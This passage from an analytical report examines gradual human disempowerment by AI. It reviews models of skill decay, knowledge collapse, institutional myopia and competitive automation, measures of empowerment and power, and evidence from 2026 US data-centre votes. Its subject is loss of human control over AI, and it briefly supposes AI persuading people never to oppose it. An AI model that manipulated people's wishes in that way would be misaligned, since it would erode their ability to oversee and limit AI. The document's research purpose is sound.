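The three blocs could eliminate AI in model two because together they could apply opposition of 1.4, and the task needed just over 1.25. As AI spreads, people might lose some of their means of opposing it, which would lower the effort ceiling below 1.4, or AI might grow faster, which would raise the opposition needed above 1.25. AI might also influence what people want, so that they never oppose it very hard.

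The table applies each change to model two, in a society that has settled at 10 units of AI activity.

| Change | Fall in activity from opposition of 0.1 | Lowest level people can reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.20 | 0 |
| Effort ceiling halves, from 1.4 to 0.7 | 0.20 | 8.3 |
| Growth rate rises from 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.13 | 7.7 |
| People never want to apply more than 0.3 | 0.20 | 0, but they stop at 9.4 |

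A little opposition still lowers activity in every row. When the ceiling halves, people who could once have got rid of AI can no longer push activity below 8.3, although their everyday influence is unchanged.

### People with less to withhold

AI could reduce the most that people can achieve through opposition without changing local responsiveness, but only if mild opposition stays as effective as before. If AI made every vote, boycott and strike half as effective, mild opposition would also achieve half as much, and people might notice. They would be less likely to notice if AI weakened only the measures they keep in reserve, such as a general strike, while votes and purchases worked as before.

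This might resemble what happens in rentier states. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares oil producers such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman with a future government funded by taxes from AI capital, and concludes that governments should tax AI use before they lose the incentive to do so. But a government that came to rely on such a tax would have a stake in AI's growth.

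Governments of this kind can still be responsive. In early 2011, as protests spread through the Arab world, the Saudi government announced about $130 billion of spending on jobs, wages and housing. It also banned demonstrations. Saudis had some influence over their pay but almost none over who governed them.

The evidence that oil revenue causes this is mixed. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil-rich countries tended to be less democratic. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tracked countries over about two centuries and found no sign that growing oil revenue made them more authoritarian. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one. If AI revenue works the same way, its effect may depend heavily on the institutions a country already has.

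Oil workers also keep some power in such states. In late 1978, striking oil workers in Iran cut off much of the Shah's revenue and helped bring down his government. Data centres need technicians too, but a limit that depends on a few thousand technicians is less secure than one that depends on a whole workforce, and AI may also take over some of the technicians' work.

Workers can also withhold their savings, which help finance firms. In the model of *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026), automation reduces wages, so workers' savings become less useful as a source of finance. Under certain conditions, reliance on them reaches zero within a finite time rather than only approaching it. The main condition is that this reliance keeps costing more than it is worth, by a margin that doesn't shrink to zero. Reliance can begin to fall while workers' savings are still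 worth their current cost. This is a theorem about the model, and it gives no date for any actual economy.

### Skills that fade with disuse

The effort ceiling also depends on what people can do without AI. Doctors who can no longer diagnose patients unaided can't realistically vote to switch off their hospital's AI.

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, model human capability H and the share of tasks that people delegate to AI, D. Both run from 0 to 1, as does the capability of AI, K:

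dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD²(1 − D)

People gain skill at the tasks they do themselves, at a rate set by α, and lose skill at the tasks they delegate to AI, at a rate set by β. Because of a small number ε, they can relearn a skill even after losing it completely. They delegate more when AI is better than they are, and when other people delegate.

For any K below 1, the equations have two stable outcomes: full skill with no delegation, and no skill with total delegation. As K rises, fewer starting points lead to full skill. In simulations of 100 people who vary at random, average capability stays above 0.8 while K is below 0.80, but drops to 0.59 at K = 0.85 and 0.16 at K = 0.90. Park and colleagues put the threshold at about 0.85, where capability falls most steeply. They estimate K by dividing AI's benchmark scores by those of human experts, which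 puts GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023.

Park and colleagues fitted each forgetting rate, β, to data. For example, they chose one β to reproduce the finding that students who had used GPT-4 for four sessions scored 17% lower on an unassisted exam than other students. They did the same for doctors, pilots and users of satellite navigation. Because they fitted one number to one observation each time, the model was almost certain to match the data.

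Park and colleagues also fitted the capability equation to mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet adoption as a measure of delegation. The equation fits well with only three parameters. They took adoption as given, so this test leaves out the second equation and therefore the feedback that produces the threshold. They say the evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

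They also overstate how hard recovery would be. They write that a decade of delegation could take centuries to undo because relearning is so slow when ε is small. Yet when they cut ε by a factor of 25, recovery took only 2.8 times as long, because relearning speeds up as skill returns. In the model, people stay dependent mainly because they keep delegating while AI is better than they are. With K at 0.90, a rule requiring people to do 40% of tasks without AI raised their capability from 0.16 to 0.53.

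### Institutions that respond too readily

Responsiveness could itself shrink the reachable set. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that AI systems built to attract attention will push officials towards whichever crisis is most visible. Responding to each crisis takes money and experts from long-term work, until institutions are "increasingly responsive yet progressively less resilient". The institutions then have less capacity to make decisions, so they delegate more of them to AI.

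In Sahoo's model, institutions lose up to 8% of their capacity a year through delegation and another 9% if they leave it unused. Capacity passes a point of no return after 15 to 20 years, or after 40 to 50 years if the rates of loss are slower and 8 to 12 if they are faster. Sahoo concludes that only the timing is uncertain.

That conclusion comes from the equation, which has no term for growth in capacity, so capacity can only fall or stay level whatever rates one chooses. The rates are loosely based on studies of outsourcing, privatisation and skill loss.

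Sahoo's only historical test is the US federal budget, where spending on prevention and long-term planning reportedly fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024. Sahoo calls this a fall from 86% to 52% of all federal spending, which can't be right, because $150 billion was only about 5% of the 2007 budget. Even a correct figure would be weak evidence about AI, which decided hardly any federal spending in those years. The mechanism is still worth taking seriously because, while it operated, government would score very well on the usual measures of responsiveness.

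### Knowledge that nobody replenishes

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) offer a more careful model in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, though they don't calibrate it to data. In the model, people make good decisions by combining general knowledge, such as how a disease works, with knowledge of their own case. When they study their own case, they also add a little to the general knowledge everyone shares. AI gives them accurate advice about their own case, so they study less. They make better decisions today, but they add less to the shared knowledge as the old knowledge goes out of date.

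Whether the stock of general knowledge, X, can collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, η, which is the percentage by which people cut their effort when its reward falls by 1%. When X is very small, the reward is proportional to √X, so effort is proportional to X^(η/2). Replacing outdated knowledge takes effort proportional to X². If η is above 4, effort shrinks faster than X² as X approaches zero and becomes too small to replace outdated knowledge.

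Below 4, better AI advice reduces general knowledge, but any society that starts with some knowledge settles at a positive level. Above 4, a society whose knowledge falls below a threshold loses the rest. More accurate AI raises the threshold, so a society can end up below it without having forgotten anything. Once AI is accurate enough, knowledge collapses from any starting point.

An elasticity of 4 is high, since it means that a 10% fall in the reward for learning would cut effort by about a third. The figure depends on how Acemoglu and colleagues model learning and rewards, so it isn't a constant that surveys could measure. They cite evidence that people contribute less to the programming site Stack Overflow now that they can ask AI, which supports the first step of the argument but not the collapse. Their basic model assumes that AI creates no general knowledge, although they mention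 that it helps design proteins. When they let AI create some, a collapsed society keeps part of its stock of general knowledge.

The thresholds in all these models show where a society drifts if nobody intervenes, but they don't by themselves show what outcomes it could reach. Acemoglu and colleagues find that a regulator could prevent collapse by making AI advice less accurate. But if η is above 4, a society with very little knowledge would lose the rest even without AI, so switching AI off would rescue it only if done before knowledge fell too low. Until then, the outcome depends on whether people can still impose a limit on AI, which in turn depends on the effort ceiling.

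### Competition that rewards adoption

Stronger drift can shrink the reachable set even if people keep all their means of influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose business to firms that give AI more authority. They add that people may stop training for jobs they expect AI to take, which would make employers need AI sooner.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models how competition can push firms to automate more than even their owners would like. Suppose ten firms can each save 10 by replacing their workers with AI. The workers each firm lays off then spend 15 less, and this loss is spread evenly over all ten firms. Each firm saves 10 by automating and bears only 1.5 of the loss it causes, so they all automate. Each then saves 10 but loses 15.

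A tax on profits doesn't slow automation. At 50%, it halves both a firm's saving from automating and its share of the loss, so automating is still profitable. A levy of 9 per automating firm would stop automation, because the saving would no longer cover both the levy and the firm's share of the loss. Voters could therefore win a large tax on AI profits, and feel that politics was working, without slowing automation. The reachable set might still include slower automation, but voters would have to choose a different tax to get it.

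Stronger drift can make a society look more responsive. In model one, where AI activity grows without limit, raising the growth rate from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the effect of a unit of opposition over two years from 3.4 to 4.9. But the level of AI activity above which people can't stop the growth falls from 2 to 1.25. A society at 1.5 would lose the ability to stop the growth just as its small efforts became more effective. In model two, at the level where growth has stopped, faster growth makes small efforts less effective, so a fall in responsiveness could be a warning.

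### Opposition that never forms

Strictly speaking, AI that changes only what people want does not change the reachable set, because people who never apply more than 0.3 could still apply 1.4. But they will bring about fewer outcomes, and in practice it may not matter much whether the other outcomes are unreachable or just never chosen.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *intrinsic variety*, the responses a system is able to make, from *effective variety*, the responses it will in fact make. A boiler that its owner has set never to run above half power has more intrinsic than effective variety. If AI persuades people never to oppose it strongly, it reduces their effective variety but not their intrinsic variety.

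Some evidence suggests that AI can change political views. Chin and colleagues cite a field experiment by Gauthier and colleagues on about 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching on the algorithmic feed moved users towards more conservative positions, and the change persisted after they switched back. Salvi and colleagues found GPT-4 more persuasive than human opponents in debates when it was given basic facts about the person it was debating. Neither result concerns opposition to AI, and changing individual opinions falls far short of preventing a mass movement. The persistence in the X experiment is more worrying, because it suggests that removing an influence may not restore people's earlier views.

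This route is also the hardest to judge. Opposition to AI may fall because AI manipulated people, or because they tried it and liked it. Local responsiveness and the outcome would be the same in both cases.

### Keeping control at one level and losing it at another

Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. The goals must not be certain to be met anyway, so a person who wants the sun to rise does not control the sunrise. This condition excludes what Barry called luck.

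On their account, control requires four things. People must be able to set and change goals. They need a working loop of observing, deciding and acting. Their subordinate goals must fit their larger ones. And they need what the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called *requisite variety*, which is enough possible responses to deal with whatever disturbances arise. Without it, a heating system may follow its thermostat perfectly all autumn and still fail to keep the house warm in a blizzard.

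Chin and colleagues report that an AI assistant at the payments company Klarna handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and resolved routine queries in under two minutes, compared with eleven for human staff. Service then deteriorated, especially in unusual cases, and Klarna decided to hire people again. There had been little sign of the problem in routine performance. Klarna could reverse its decision because there were still people to hire, but a whole economy might not have that option after a generation of automation.

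Control also depends on the goal. A delivery company can control when parcels arrive without controlling how each driver steers. A society might keep control over the price, safety and manners of its AI systems but lose control over whether it depends on them. Elections about price, safety and manners could still be lively and effective. Chin and colleagues note that loss of control is common and often harmless, and that what matters is whether people can recover from it.

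Chin and colleagues define being in control as achieving the plausible goals one sets. A society could remain in control under this definition by giving up each goal as it became unattainable. They partly avoid this problem by also asking whether someone controls a particular goal. That is the question to ask about a halt to AI, even if nobody currently wants one.

### What gradual accounts omit

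Jedlička complains that gradual scenarios leave out society's reaction, and this criticism applies even more strongly to the formal models. Park and colleagues' equations don't include protests, and Acemoglu and colleagues' model leaves out campaigns for better schools. Such reactions could raise actual effort long before any threshold is reached.

Jedlička lists several mechanisms that the scenarios neglect. People respond to what they believe about AI, just as depositors can ruin a sound bank because they believe it will fail. Expected job losses could therefore provoke a movement before they occur. The workers at risk now include many skilled professionals, who may organise better than the weavers who broke machines in 1811. The European Union's labour protections and the Chinese Communist Party's control of the economy could also each slow or redirect AI in ways that the United States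 would not, so he thinks a single worldwide decline is unlikely.

He calls the most extreme case a *social singularity*, in which people's response to the expected arrival of very advanced AI becomes powerful enough to change its course. In this report's terms, effort would jump towards its ceiling while the ceiling was still high.

Some of the mechanisms Jedlička describes could make change harder. Early technical choices can be hard to reverse, and people whose income depends on AI may form a bloc that defends it. Others may become attached to AI companions, although people who feel that AI restricts their freedom may rebel against it. Jedlička accepts that a failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades, and that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any upheaval. His argument is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but it doesn't show that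 resistance would succeed. He doesn't estimate how strong any of these mechanisms is.

### How AI could widen people's reach

AI could also enlarge the reachable set. Better forecasting would help most where delay is harmful. In model one, a society at 1.5 has only about seven months to start opposing AI. A reliable warning would let people act while their existing effort was still enough, without raising the ceiling.

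Better bargaining could turn separate efforts into a joint one. If AI helped the three blocs draft terms they could all accept and check that each was keeping its promises, the joint effort might start sooner and be less likely to fall apart. There is some evidence that AI can help with the drafting. In a 2024 study by Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues, groups of people in Britain preferred statements of common ground written by an AI system to those written by human mediators, and were less divided after reading them. This is limited evidence about treaties, because agreeing on a statement is much easier than keeping a treaty.

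AI could also help people share what they know. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, pooling human knowledge more widely always improves welfare and raises the accuracy that AI can reach before knowledge collapses. But for very large communities, that limit rises only with the logarithm of the community's size, so each tenfold increase in size adds about the same modest amount. Chin and colleagues suggest designing social media to promote posts that appeal across political divides, and using AI to support deliberation among large numbers of people.

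People who want more AI could use the same coordination tools, and firms with large computing budgets may use them better. Relying on AI to coordinate would also make some targets harder to reach than others. A coalition that stopped the training of stronger models could keep using existing ones to monitor the agreement, but one that wanted to return AI deployment to its 2023 level might have to give up some of the systems it relied on to coordinate.

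## What small observed changes can reveal about large ones

Nobody has yet seen a large population try as hard as it can to halt AI, in any of the three senses. Researchers mostly observe ordinary politics, in which opinion shifts by a few points and policy changes slightly in response. Using estimates of policy responsiveness to judge whether a halt is reachable therefore means extrapolating to wishes far stronger than those in the data.

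Suppose two societies follow model two, in which AI activity settles at 10 units if nobody opposes it. One has an effort ceiling of 0.7 and the other 1.4. In both, the wish for less AI, meaning the opposition people would apply if nothing limited them, has so far varied only between 0 and 0.3.

| Wish for less AI | Activity with a ceiling of 0.7 | Activity with a ceiling of 1.4 | Straight line fitted to the first four rows |
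| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| 0.2 | 9.6 | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 0.3 | 9.4 | 9.4 | 9.4 |
| 0.7 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.5 |
| 1.4 | 8.3 | 0 | 7.0 |

The two societies have identical records, so no statistical method could distinguish them. In the last row, the straight-line prediction is too high for one society and too low for the other.

A researcher who knew that model two was the right equation could calculate from the first two rows alone that getting rid of AI takes opposition above 1.25. But those rows contain no information about the ceiling, because neither society has come near it.

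### How far the data reach

King and Zeng (2006), in *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals*, ask how much a US president's approval would fall if inflation rose by 2 percentage points, and how much if it rose by 200. An equation fitted to American data can estimate the first effect fairly well. It also gives an estimate and a margin of error for the second, but that margin is valid only if the equation still holds after a 200-point rise. Looking for a better equation doesn't help, because without data from such extreme conditions, nobody can tell which of the equations that fit the existing data would hold there.

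They prove that the largest possible disagreement between two equations grows with distance from the data. If the equations agree at the centre of the data and their slopes never exceed L₁ and L₂, then at a distance d from the centre each prediction can have changed by at most its maximum slope times d. The changes may be in opposite directions, so the predictions can differ by up to (L₁ + L₂)d, though they may be much closer. However, the proof excludes equations with sudden jumps, and the society with a ceiling of 1.4 has one. Activity there settles near 5 if opposition is just below 1.25 and falls to zero if it is just above. Where jumps are possible, two equations can disagree badly even a short distance from the data.

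King and Zeng also propose testing whether a question lies within the data by checking whether it falls inside the convex hull of the observations. With two variables, the hull is the shape formed by a rubber band stretched around the plotted points, and the same idea extends to any number of variables. Answering a question inside the hull requires interpolation, while answering one outside it requires extrapolation.

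One application of the test used data on countries' political systems, trade, infant mortality and other characteristics. A hypothetical autocratic Canada in 1996 lies outside the hull because no autocracy in the data resembled Canada closely enough. A fully democratic Saudi Arabia in the same year also lies outside. An autocratic Poland in 1990 and a fully democratic Hungary in 1989 lie inside. When every full democracy was hypothetically changed to an autocracy and every autocracy to a full democracy, only 28.4% of the 5,814 cases fell inside.

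Returning AI deployment to its 2023 level in a society that has since reorganised around AI would surely fail this test. Passing it would be only weak evidence that the data can answer a question, since the question can lie inside the hull but far from any observation. The result also depends on which variables researchers include. If they left out dependence on AI, a halt might appear to lie within the data, close to cases where countries gave up technologies they hardly relied on.

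Replying to critics in *Empirical versus Theoretical Claims about Extreme Counterfactuals*, King and Zeng (2009) accept that their test may be too strict for a researcher who knows the right equation, but add that researchers usually don't. An engineer can calculate a car's stopping distance at an untested speed because the theory of braking is good, but there is no comparable theory of how societies give up technologies.

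Even an equation well supported by past data can fail to predict the effects of a new policy, because people may change their behavior in response. Robert Lucas made this argument in 1976, and economists call it the Lucas critique. For example, higher inflation seemed to go with lower unemployment in earlier data. But if a government deliberately kept inflation high, workers and firms would come to expect it and set wages and prices accordingly, and unemployment would drift back up.

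Data on mild opposition to AI have the same weakness, because firms responded to it expecting it to stay mild. If they expected a law returning deployment to its 2023 level, they might move their computing abroad or spend heavily on fighting the law. They might instead stop building data centres they expected to have to close, which would make the target easier to reach. Researchers can't infer from the slope measured under mild opposition which response firms would choose.

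### Three choices that can reverse a verdict

Any measure of influence must specify the size of the change in people's wishes, the directions in which those wishes may change, and the time horizon. Each of these choices can affect which of two societies scores higher.

Two invented towns change their cycle lanes in response to support for cycling. Northtown adds 2 km of lanes for each point that support rises and removes 2 km for each point it falls. It does this within a year, but its budget limits the total change to 10 km. Southtown adds 1 km for each point that support rises, up to 40 km, but takes three years to do so. An agreement with the national government forbids it to remove any lanes.

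| Change in support | Horizon | Northtown | Southtown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up 3 points | 5 years | 6 km more | 3 km more |
| Up 30 points | 5 years | 10 km more | 30 km more |
| Up 30 points | 1 year | 10 km more | No change |
| Down 30 points | 5 years | 10 km fewer | No change |

Over five years, Northtown responds more to a small rise in support and Southtown to a large one. Northtown again responds more if the horizon is cut to one year, or if support falls instead of rising. For AI, the choice of direction may matter most. A society might find it easy to get more AI, or a different kind of AI, but very hard to get less. That society could still score high on a measure that averaged over all directions.

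### Counting reachable outcomes

One way to avoid choosing a particular wish is to count everything people could bring about. In 2005 the computer scientists Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called *empowerment*, the most information that an agent's actions can carry into the state of its surroundings some number of steps later:

Empowerment = max I(A; S).

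Here A is the sequence of actions, S is the later state, and I is their mutual information, which is how much one learns about the actions, on average, from seeing the later state. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions.

If every action has one certain result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani's *Empowerment* (2013) explains. An agent that can reach eight states has 3 bits of empowerment. Actions with the same effect count only once. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which do the same thing. Its empowerment is 1 bit, the same as if it had two actions with different effects.

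Two systems can have the same slope but different empowerment. Suppose countries A and B each have 15 units of AI deployment, and each unit of opposition removes one unit of deployment. Opposition comes in whole units, and A can apply up to 3 while B can apply up to 15. The slope is −1 in both countries. But A can reach only four levels of deployment, from 15 down to 12, so its empowerment is 2 bits, while B can reach 16 levels, from 15 down to zero, so its empowerment is 4 bits.

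Now suppose A's people can also choose among four accents for their AI assistants. They then have 4 × 4 = 16 possible outcomes, or 4 bits, the same as B, but they still can't get deployment below 12.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) compares two ways a robot could assist a person who has one of four goals. The robot can block all four goals but let the person flip seven switches unrelated to them, which gives the person 9 bits of empowerment over three steps. Or it can freeze the switches and let the person attain any of the four goals, which gives 3.7 bits. A robot that maximised empowerment would choose the first option, even though it prevents the person from attaining their goal.

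Empowerment measures the control people could exert, which may be much more than they do exert. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) compares a hiker on a mountain peak, who could take any of several trails, with one walking down a trail. Records of votes and purchases show the choices people made, but not the other choices they could have made.

Ji and colleagues also prove that when the number of possible states is finite, high empowerment guarantees some ability to adapt to a new goal if the goal is equally likely to lie in any direction. If some directions are more likely than others, an agent with high empowerment may be unable to adapt at all. This could be true of a society that might one day want much less AI but is unlikely to want much more.

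### Counting goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, bring goals into the measurement. Each goal R gives every state a score. For each goal, they find the best total score V*(s) that an agent could obtain starting from state s, and then average over many goals:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets an effective time horizon by giving later states less weight. Subtracting R(s) removes the score of the present state, which the agent can't change. The factor in front keeps the result on the same scale as the scores.

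In the two-country example, suppose that outcomes are scored at random between 0 and 1 for each goal, and that each country can move to any reachable outcome in one step and stay there. The best of k random scores averages k/(k + 1). Without the choice of accents, A's POWER is 0.8 and B's is 0.94. The gap is small because even four random outcomes usually include a fairly good one. But if the only goal is to have no AI deployment, A scores 0 and B scores 1. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that POWER depends on which goals one includes.

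"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" criticises empowerment for requiring an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead. In one of the paper's examples, empowerment depends on whether that number is even or odd, so it never converges as the number grows. POWER does converge as the discount factor γ approaches 1, but someone who cares about a deadline must still choose γ.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, take account of how people actually behave. For each possible goal, they estimate the probability C that a person pursuing it would attain it, with later success counting for less. The person's power is then

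log₂ (sum of C^ζ over all possible goals).

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from a list of requirements, such as that adding an unattainable goal should change nothing. A person who is certain to attain whichever of k goals they choose has power log₂ k. Values of ζ above 1 give more weight to reliability. With ζ = 2, which Heitzig and Potham favour, a choice between two certain results gives 1 bit of power, while a choice between two coin tosses, with four possible results in all, gives 0 bits.

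By this measure, extra options can reduce power. Suppose people are 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other option. With four options, they pick the one they want 87% of the time and have 1.6 bits of power. With 19 options, they have 2.4 bits, the maximum. With 100, they pick the one they want only 17% of the time, and their power falls to 1.5 bits.

The measure has a serious gap for judging a halt because it combines the power of individuals, which, like adding up Sen's capability sets, doesn't show what people could achieve together. Heitzig and Potham mention only in a footnote that one could define a group's power in a similar way.

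### Options that people don't understand

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, describes an AI that hands someone a remote control for the universe without explaining the buttons. The person can now bring about almost anything but isn't much more powerful. Turner and colleagues make the same point with a lottery. Some ticket will win and anyone may choose it, but it would be odd to conclude that everyone has the power to win.

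They replace the best possible course of action with the best one the agent knows. In their example, an agent could end up in any of five final states, but two of them can each be reached only by finding a single action among an astronomical number. If each final state has a random score between 0 and 1, an agent that can't find those actions has a POWER of 0.75 instead of 0.83. In an earlier proposal, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) assume that people expect the AI to do the worst thing it has not ruled out. An AI system that maximised people's power would therefore have a reason to label its buttons and keep its promises.

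The reachable set includes outcomes that people don't yet know how to bring about. Including them is appropriate when asking whether a halt to AI training is impossible, but misleading when asking whether people could carry one out next year. Options that people don't understand still have some value because people can learn, but the time this takes counts towards the horizon.

### Telling help from loss of control

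Figures for AI adoption don't show whether people are losing control. If all programmers use AI to write their code, they may no longer understand their software, or they may simply be getting more done. The forum post suggests interviewing them.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for ones that could distort users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. The most common severe problem, a potential to distort beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In separate feedback data, users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion more favourably than average, so user satisfaction is a poor guide to this risk.

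The low rates are reassuring about individual users but are only weak evidence about which outcomes a society can reach. Sharma and colleagues count people as empowered if they see their situation accurately and act on their own values within it, which even a prisoner can do. They also don't regard losing a skill as disempowering in itself, and give the example of someone who has satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars. That is reasonable for one traveller, but the lost skill matters to whether a whole country could do without satellites.

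AI can also help its user at someone else's expense, and a survey of satisfied users would not show that harm. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained simulated assistants to move boxes in small grid worlds to increase one person's empowerment. A bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of these worlds, depending on the conditions. Yang and colleagues note that the bystander might still end up in the same places as before, but with less control over which one.

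Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose a measure that could use records of real interactions. Let P be how often people get what they are pursuing, and Q how often the outcome would satisfy a randomly chosen goal. Then

P log₂(P/Q) + (1 − P) log₂((1 − P)/(1 − Q))

is a lower bound on how much outcomes reveal about people's goals. With four equally likely goals, a success rate of 90% and a chance rate of 25%, it is about 1.4 bits out of a possible 2. The formula has to be read together with P, because it also gives 0.4 bits if people never get what they want. A system that reliably thwarts people's wishes reveals something about them too. More importantly, the records include only goals that people have pursued. If nobody has tried to halt AI, they give no information about whether a halt would succeed, and the original problem returns.

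### Rehearsing a reversal

The most direct way to learn about a large change is to make one. In a reversal drill, an organisation would switch off its AI and work without it for a time. A hospital that did this for a week would learn which diagnoses its doctors could still make. The forum post suggests a smaller test: sending the people who oversee an AI system some decisions they should reject, to see whether they notice. A commenter replies that this test ignores institutional incentives, such as a fear of liability, which may also cause overseers to fail.

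If one hospital passed a drill without AI, that wouldn't show that a whole society could manage without it. The hospital can send difficult cases to others that still have their AI, and its staff can work overtime for a week but not for a year. A pass also goes out of date, since in Park and colleagues' model people can keep losing skills as long as they delegate. A failure would show only that the hospital couldn't manage immediately, and it might manage if it had two years to retrain its staff.

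RAND's proposal would be easier to apply widely. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations benchmark their ability to restore human decision-making if people began to lose influence faster. Restoring it would require expertise, institutional knowledge and means of deliberation, which organisations would need to keep. Lacking any of these would be a clear warning, but having them all wouldn't prove that they worked together. The benchmark also covers only who makes decisions, and a government staffed entirely by people might still be unable to stop AI deployment from growing.

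Analysts can use stress scenarios to study changes that would be too disruptive to try out. Bank regulators, for example, imagine a deep recession and calculate which banks would survive it. A scenario for AI might begin with 70% of voters wanting AI deployment returned to its 2023 level within five years. Analysts would then work out which laws this would require, who could enforce them, how firms would respond and which services would fail. They might discover unnoticed obstacles, but their conclusions would rest on assumptions about conditions they had no data on. Ireland's two largest banks passed the European regulators' stress tests in July 2010, but by November the country needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

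The most direct way to study reach is to compute a capture basin, the set of states from which a target is still attainable. Kittel, Koch and colleagues (2017) explain in *Operationalization of Topology of Sustainable Management to Estimate Qualitatively Different Regions* that the calculation requires equations for the drift, a list of possible efforts and a definition of the target. The method works on a grid of limited size, so they compress variables that have no upper limit, such as economic output, into a range from 0 to 1. They also rescale time so that one calculation can handle both fast and slow changes. Rescaling time doesn't affect whether people can ever reach the target, but the result no longer shows whether they can reach it by a deadline.

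A computed basin is only as accurate as the equations and effort ceiling used to compute it. Small shifts in preference wouldn't reveal a wrong estimate of the ceiling. Drills in which many hospitals, firms and ministries work without AI might, because people can refuse AI only to the extent that they can manage without it.

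## Is halting AI outside the reachable set?

Nobody has measured how hard a whole society can push, so anyone who says that people can no longer halt AI has to argue for it. The argument runs as follows:

1. Outcomes follow modest shifts in opinion about AI.
2. A halt takes far more effort than those shifts produce.
3. The most effort people can apply is too weak to overcome the drift, including competition between firms and between countries.
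4. A halt is therefore unreachable, even if most people want one.

The conclusion needs only the premise about available effort. The first two premises could both be true even if people could halt AI. For example, countries adjust their budgets slightly every year, but they have also fought major wars, which take vastly more effort. The first two premises explain how people could overlook the problem, since a government that responds to small complaints can look capable of stopping AI.

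### Whether policy follows opinion about AI

In AP-NORC's October 2026 poll, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 64% of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8% said too slowly. Policy has moved in the same direction, but that doesn't show that public opinion caused the change.

Three states have passed laws on frontier AI, but none limits how much AI anyone may train or deploy. California's requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline. Illinois will also require annual independent audits from 2028. These laws are hard to attribute to a shift in public opinion. California's governor vetoed a stronger bill in 2024, although polls had found majority support for it. He signed the present law a year later, after an expert panel had recommended more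 transparency and Anthropic had endorsed the bill. Public concern probably helped, but it also helped that a leading developer found the bill acceptable.

The November 2026 votes on data centres are a much clearer case, because the vote was itself the decision. The industry lost 40 of 41 local ballot measures (Stanciuc 2026, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*). These places were not a random sample, since measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised. The voters also had several motives. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, lists electricity costs, land use and local control alongside the expansion of AI, and Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, emphasises utility bills and pollution. Many of these voters would presumably be satisfied if the data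 centre were built somewhere else.

A data centre banned in one town may well be built somewhere else. After the election, the journalist Casey Newton warned that AI companies can move banned data centres to other states or countries, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). If a town's ban sends a 100-megawatt project to the next county, the town's capacity is 100 megawatts lower than it would have been, and the country's is the same. Local responsiveness, in the technical sense, is then large for the town's capacity and zero for the country's.

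Bans covering whole states would be harder to avoid. In Texas, Gina Hinojosa won the governorship after calling for a moratorium on new data centres until the legislature could pass restrictions. James Talarico, who won a Senate seat there, wanted to end a tax exemption whose cost is approaching a projected $3.3 billion, as Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. The morning after the election, Goldman Sachs told investors to expect short-term moratoria that could affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US capacity. Hashim (2026) cites this warning in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* and thinks a strong federal law on frontier models is now likely in early 2027.

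But the polls seem to conflict on whether opinion about AI produced the Democratic victory that made such a law likely. In an NBC exit poll cited by Gage (2026) in *The AI Factions*, 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan reported that AI came last among the issues that drove votes, at 1%. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions, because a voter can call AI a major factor and still put prices first. Buchanan's respondents did want Democrats to crack down on AI companies, according to Mills (2026) in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

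Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost as AI boosters and concluded that boosters were the most likely to lose. That conclusion requires a comparison with the Republicans who kept their seats, many of whom were probably boosters too, since Republicans in Congress lean towards data centres on average. The evidence from campaign money is also inconclusive. Gage reports that all 11 candidates targeted by two groups critical of the AI industry lost, but a great many Republicans lost that year, and the groups may have picked vulnerable ones.

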